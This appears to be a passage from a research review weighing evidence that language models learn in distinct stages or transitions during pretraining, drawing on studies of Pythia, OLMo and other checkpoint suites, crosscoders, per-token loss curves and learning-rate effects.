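Michaelov and colleagues included nine additional training runs with different random seeds for the Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The coefficient curves were almost identical across seeds. In the small models they trained themselves, log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards, even between architectures. They had only one run of each Pythia model above 410 million parameters.

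These curves average over tens of thousands of words, which could hide differences in individual transitions. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) tested agreement at a much finer level. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, changing the seed and data order each time, and recorded the loss on one million individual tokens in context.

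They also chose the checkpoints for this purpose. The interval between checkpoints grew steadily from 100 steps to 25,000, giving 222 checkpoints per run. From about step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are no more than 0.12 apart in log time. This is close enough to show two peaks when transitions with a log width of 0.1 are at the smallest separable distance.

Chang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a smoothed curve of 25 linear segments in log time, rather than a sigmoid. This curve can rise as well as fall, and doesn't require learning to be abrupt. A typical token's curve was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

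Much of that figure may reflect the level of the loss rather than the timing of learning. A token that is easy to predict has a low loss curve in every run, regardless of when the model learned it. The researchers' "age of acquisition" isolates timing better. It is the step at which the fitted loss first passes the halfway point between random guessing and its minimum, and its correlation between runs is 0.84.

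Even the age of acquisition may give the time of the wrong change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Suppose learning a token's overall frequency reduces its loss to 8 bits, and learning a later skill reduces it to 2. The model passes the halfway point, 8.8 bits, while learning the frequency, so the age of acquisition doesn't show when it learned the skill.

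The rises in loss are more informative. Chang and colleagues add up the increases along each fitted curve and call the result "forgettability". It correlates at 0.79 between runs, and the example tokens show peaks and dips at similar times. Noise specific to one run would not produce this agreement, so it is good evidence that individual predictions pass through several distinct changes, at least in a model of this size. It doesn't show that the changes are abrupt, because gradual changes can be just as reproducible.

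### Tracking features with a crosscoder

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called a crosscoder to study what changes inside a larger model. When a transformer processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers often have no clear meaning because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, tends to have a clearer meaning, such as "plural noun".

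Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would produce unrelated dictionaries. A crosscoder analyses all the checkpoints together and gives each feature the same strength at every checkpoint. For a token $x$ and checkpoint $\theta$, it approximates the activations by

$$\hat a^\theta(x)=b^\theta+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^\theta,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the shared strength of feature $i$ and $d_i^\theta$ is the feature's vector at that checkpoint. Training reduces the approximation error and also penalises the product of $f_i(x)$ and the length of $d_i^\theta$. If a feature is of no use at some checkpoint, its vector shrinks there. The length of the vector across checkpoints therefore serves as the feature's time profile.

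This is another factorisation of many-channel data. It relies on each feature being active on few tokens and allows a time profile of any shape. Ge and colleagues checked the lengths by training simple classifiers to detect when a feature was active. The classifiers' errors correlated with the lengths at −0.87 on average.

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features were present in the untrained model and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that point, the models mainly learned the frequencies of words and word pairs, and their loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call the two periods a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

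Their figures on how long features last support a common starting time. In the smaller model, most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that was absent before step 1,000 could exceed 60% only if it appeared by step 2,000 and lasted until nearly the end.

The change in the direction of the features' vectors around step 1,000, which the researchers describe as a universal turning point, is weaker evidence. The directions before and after that step are nearly unrelated, but the vector of a feature that hasn't formed yet is close to zero, so its direction has little meaning.

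Features start at similar times but develop at different speeds. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt growth. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form earlier, in a window that corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400. Perhaps the first heads form then, and features for particular kinds of repetition follow much later. If so, the burst of induction heads begins a long series of smaller transitions.

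The checkpoints before and after step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the data can't show how abruptly the second phase begins. Ge and colleagues studied one run of each model and did not compare their two-phase account with a gradual one. The effect of model size on the number of features is also unclear, because the crosscoder for the larger model had a dictionary only a third the size of the smaller model's.

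### Choosing the checkpoints in advance

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) first plotted accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of activations between checkpoints for Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They then selected four checkpoints per model where these measures seemed to shift or settle, and trained crosscoders on two or three of them at a time.

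| Model | Selected checkpoints (training tokens) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The researchers therefore assume stage boundaries and examine what changed between them. They acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can affect their conclusions. Three points also can't determine a transition, since a single sigmoid has four unknowns.

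Within these limits, the three models developed in similar ways, but after different numbers of training tokens. Early features often responded to specific tokens, and later ones to more general grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features shared between languages replaced many that had been specific to one language. The models differ in training data and in how often their developers saved checkpoints, so these differences in timing are not evidence against common stages.

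Bayazit and colleagues also used the crosscoders to estimate how much each feature contributed to correct agreement at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, accuracy stayed stable after 4 billion tokens, but new features continued to appear and gain influence. Some features also lost influence and regained it. For example, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its estimated effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. A stage defined by accuracy would leave out these later changes.

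### A jump between two checkpoints

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* makes the stronger claim that Pythia-1.4B undergoes a phase transition between steps 256 and 512. For each layer and document, the paper reduces the activations to two numbers. One measures how far the document's average activation is from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The other measures how many directions that variation occupies. In the resulting diagram, the deeper layers of eight fully trained models from other families all fall in the same small region, which the paper calls the working phase.

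At step 256, almost none of the points from Pythia's deeper layers lie in this region, but at step 512 most of them do. Like accuracy, the fraction of points inside the region can jump even when the points move smoothly. If the points are normally distributed, moving their average from two standard deviations outside the boundary to two inside raises the fraction from 2% to 98%.

A second measurement, the "inertia coefficient", avoids this problem. It describes how well the change made by one layer predicts the change made by the next. Its fitted value is 0.54 before the jump and close to zero afterwards. A third measurement, the rate at which different documents' paths through the layers converge, turns positive without jumping, although estimating it required pooling several checkpoints.

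There is no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so the change could have been gradual over that interval. At step 0, 89% of the points were already in the working phase, although the inertia coefficient still had its early value. The fraction therefore fell before it jumped back. The study covers one run, and no one saved the checkpoints needed to tell whether the jump is sharp enough to be called a "phase transition".

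Studies of Pythia place the main early change at different times. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it comes between steps 256 and 512. The PELT analysis of the 410-million-parameter model put it at step 256, while Ge and colleagues' features start at around step 1,000. In Pythia-1B, grammatical accuracy rises between about steps 64 and 2,000. These results could reflect one broad stage or several transitions in sequence. The suite has only six checkpoints from step 64 to step 2,000, which is too few to tell which.

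### Boundaries that come from the training recipe

Changes in the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, can also create an apparent boundary. Pythia's training configuration raises the learning rate over the first 1% of the run, until about step 1,430, and most of the proposed early boundaries fall within this period. In the OPT run, learning rate changes could have created apparent boundaries throughout training.

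Lowering the learning rate can also reduce the loss without teaching the model anything new. Near a minimum, random variation between batches keeps the parameters moving around it. For a single parameter with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$, the average excess loss is about $\eta s^2/4$. If this noise adds 0.2 nats to a model's loss, cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about 0.18 nats, which looks like a transition on a loss curve.

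A change of data can have a larger effect. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 divide its training into pretraining and a shorter period of "mid-training". *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.96 to 1.59 between step 760,000 and the end of pretraining, then reached 6.39 after mid-training. Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.43 to 22.29. A change-point method would probably place a boundary at the switch to mid-training. That boundary would be real, but it would reflect the developers' decision to change the training recipe.

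The released OLMo 2 model creates a further difficulty because it isn't a point on any single training trajectory. Its developers make it by averaging the models from several mid-training runs. The developers' use of the word "stage" can also cause confusion. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists OLMo 3 checkpoints under three "stages", but these are parts of the training recipe, each with its own step count.

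Researchers can test whether a boundary between stages comes from the training recipe by repeating the relevant part of training with a different schedule. If the boundary moves when they lengthen the initial rise in the learning rate, the schedule at least partly controls its timing. Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed doesn't help, because they all share the artefacts of the same recipe.

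### Evidence from models with up to 32 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues applied trajectory PCA to models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their analysis is now mainly of historical interest because they had few checkpoints and PCA easily produces turning points.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* examines whether nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn skills in a similar order. It tests about 20 checkpoints per model on 91 simple tasks and counts a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold. The order is similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

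But this agreement doesn't hold when each task is dated by the checkpoint at which the model reaches a given share of its own best accuracy on that task. When a task is dated by a fixed accuracy threshold, the date depends on the task's difficulty as well as the timing of the transition. Suppose two tasks improve along sigmoids with the same midpoint and width, but one levels off at 100% accuracy and the other at 85%. The first passes 80% accuracy 1.4 widths after the midpoint, and the second passes it 2.8 widths after. If the second task is harder for every model, it will come second in every model, even though both transitions happen at the same time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for a common sequence of transitions.

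The checkpoints are also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so they miss almost all of the early changes seen in Pythia. More detailed releases don't fully solve this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses an early-training release of OLMo-2 1B with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, up to step 36,000. This is the same spacing as Pythia's regular checkpoints, but the release has none between steps 0 and 1,000.

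*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters learn to compare entities, such as the areas of two countries. It uses a regression to track which strategy dominates at each of 26 checkpoints. The smaller models don't learn the task reliably, so most of the analysis covers only the 32-billion-parameter model. The design can therefore be used to test for phases in a large model, but not whether they become more or less distinct with size. The error bars show variation across three prompt wordings, not across training runs.

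The earliest checkpoints in that study are at step 1,000, which for OLMo-2 7B is after about 4.3 billion tokens. Pythia-1B already had more than 90% accuracy on grammatical agreement after 4 billion tokens. If OLMo-2 7B learned at a similar rate per token, its first phase would have ended before its first checkpoint in the study.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes training as a period in which representations expand, followed by one in which they become more compressed. OLMo-2 1B and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 both show these periods, but only the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models approach the theoretical bound on compression. This suggests that the broad pattern holds at larger sizes. The smallest SmolLM2 models show little compression, perhaps partly because their checkpoints start late.

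### Broad stages and individual transitions

The evidence for broad stages is fairly good in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Models of very different sizes and architectures first learn word frequencies and then make more use of context, and the crosscoder results from Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B fit this order. The evidence for any particular number of stages, or for sharp boundaries between them, is much weaker. None of these studies compared its stages with a gradual alternative on held-out data.

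The best evidence for individual transitions comes from losses on single tokens, which Chang and colleagues recorded in a model with 124 million parameters and Wang, Yang and colleagues in one with 1.5 billion. Evidence from crosscoder features extends to 6.9 billion parameters, but without repeated runs. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size for the emergence of features, but a threshold locates a transition without measuring its width. The hypothesis that scale blurs transitions is plausible but untested, because none of these studies measures the number, widths and spacing of transitions with the same method at several model sizes.

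| Model size | Repeated seeds in these studies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 410 million | Up to ten runs per size | Few checkpoints around the early changes in Pythia |
| 1 to 13 billion | None for the stage analyses | Agreement between runs, and early checkpoints outside Pythia |
| 32 billion | None | Early checkpoints and comparable smaller models |
| Above 32 billion | No models studied | Any evidence about stages |
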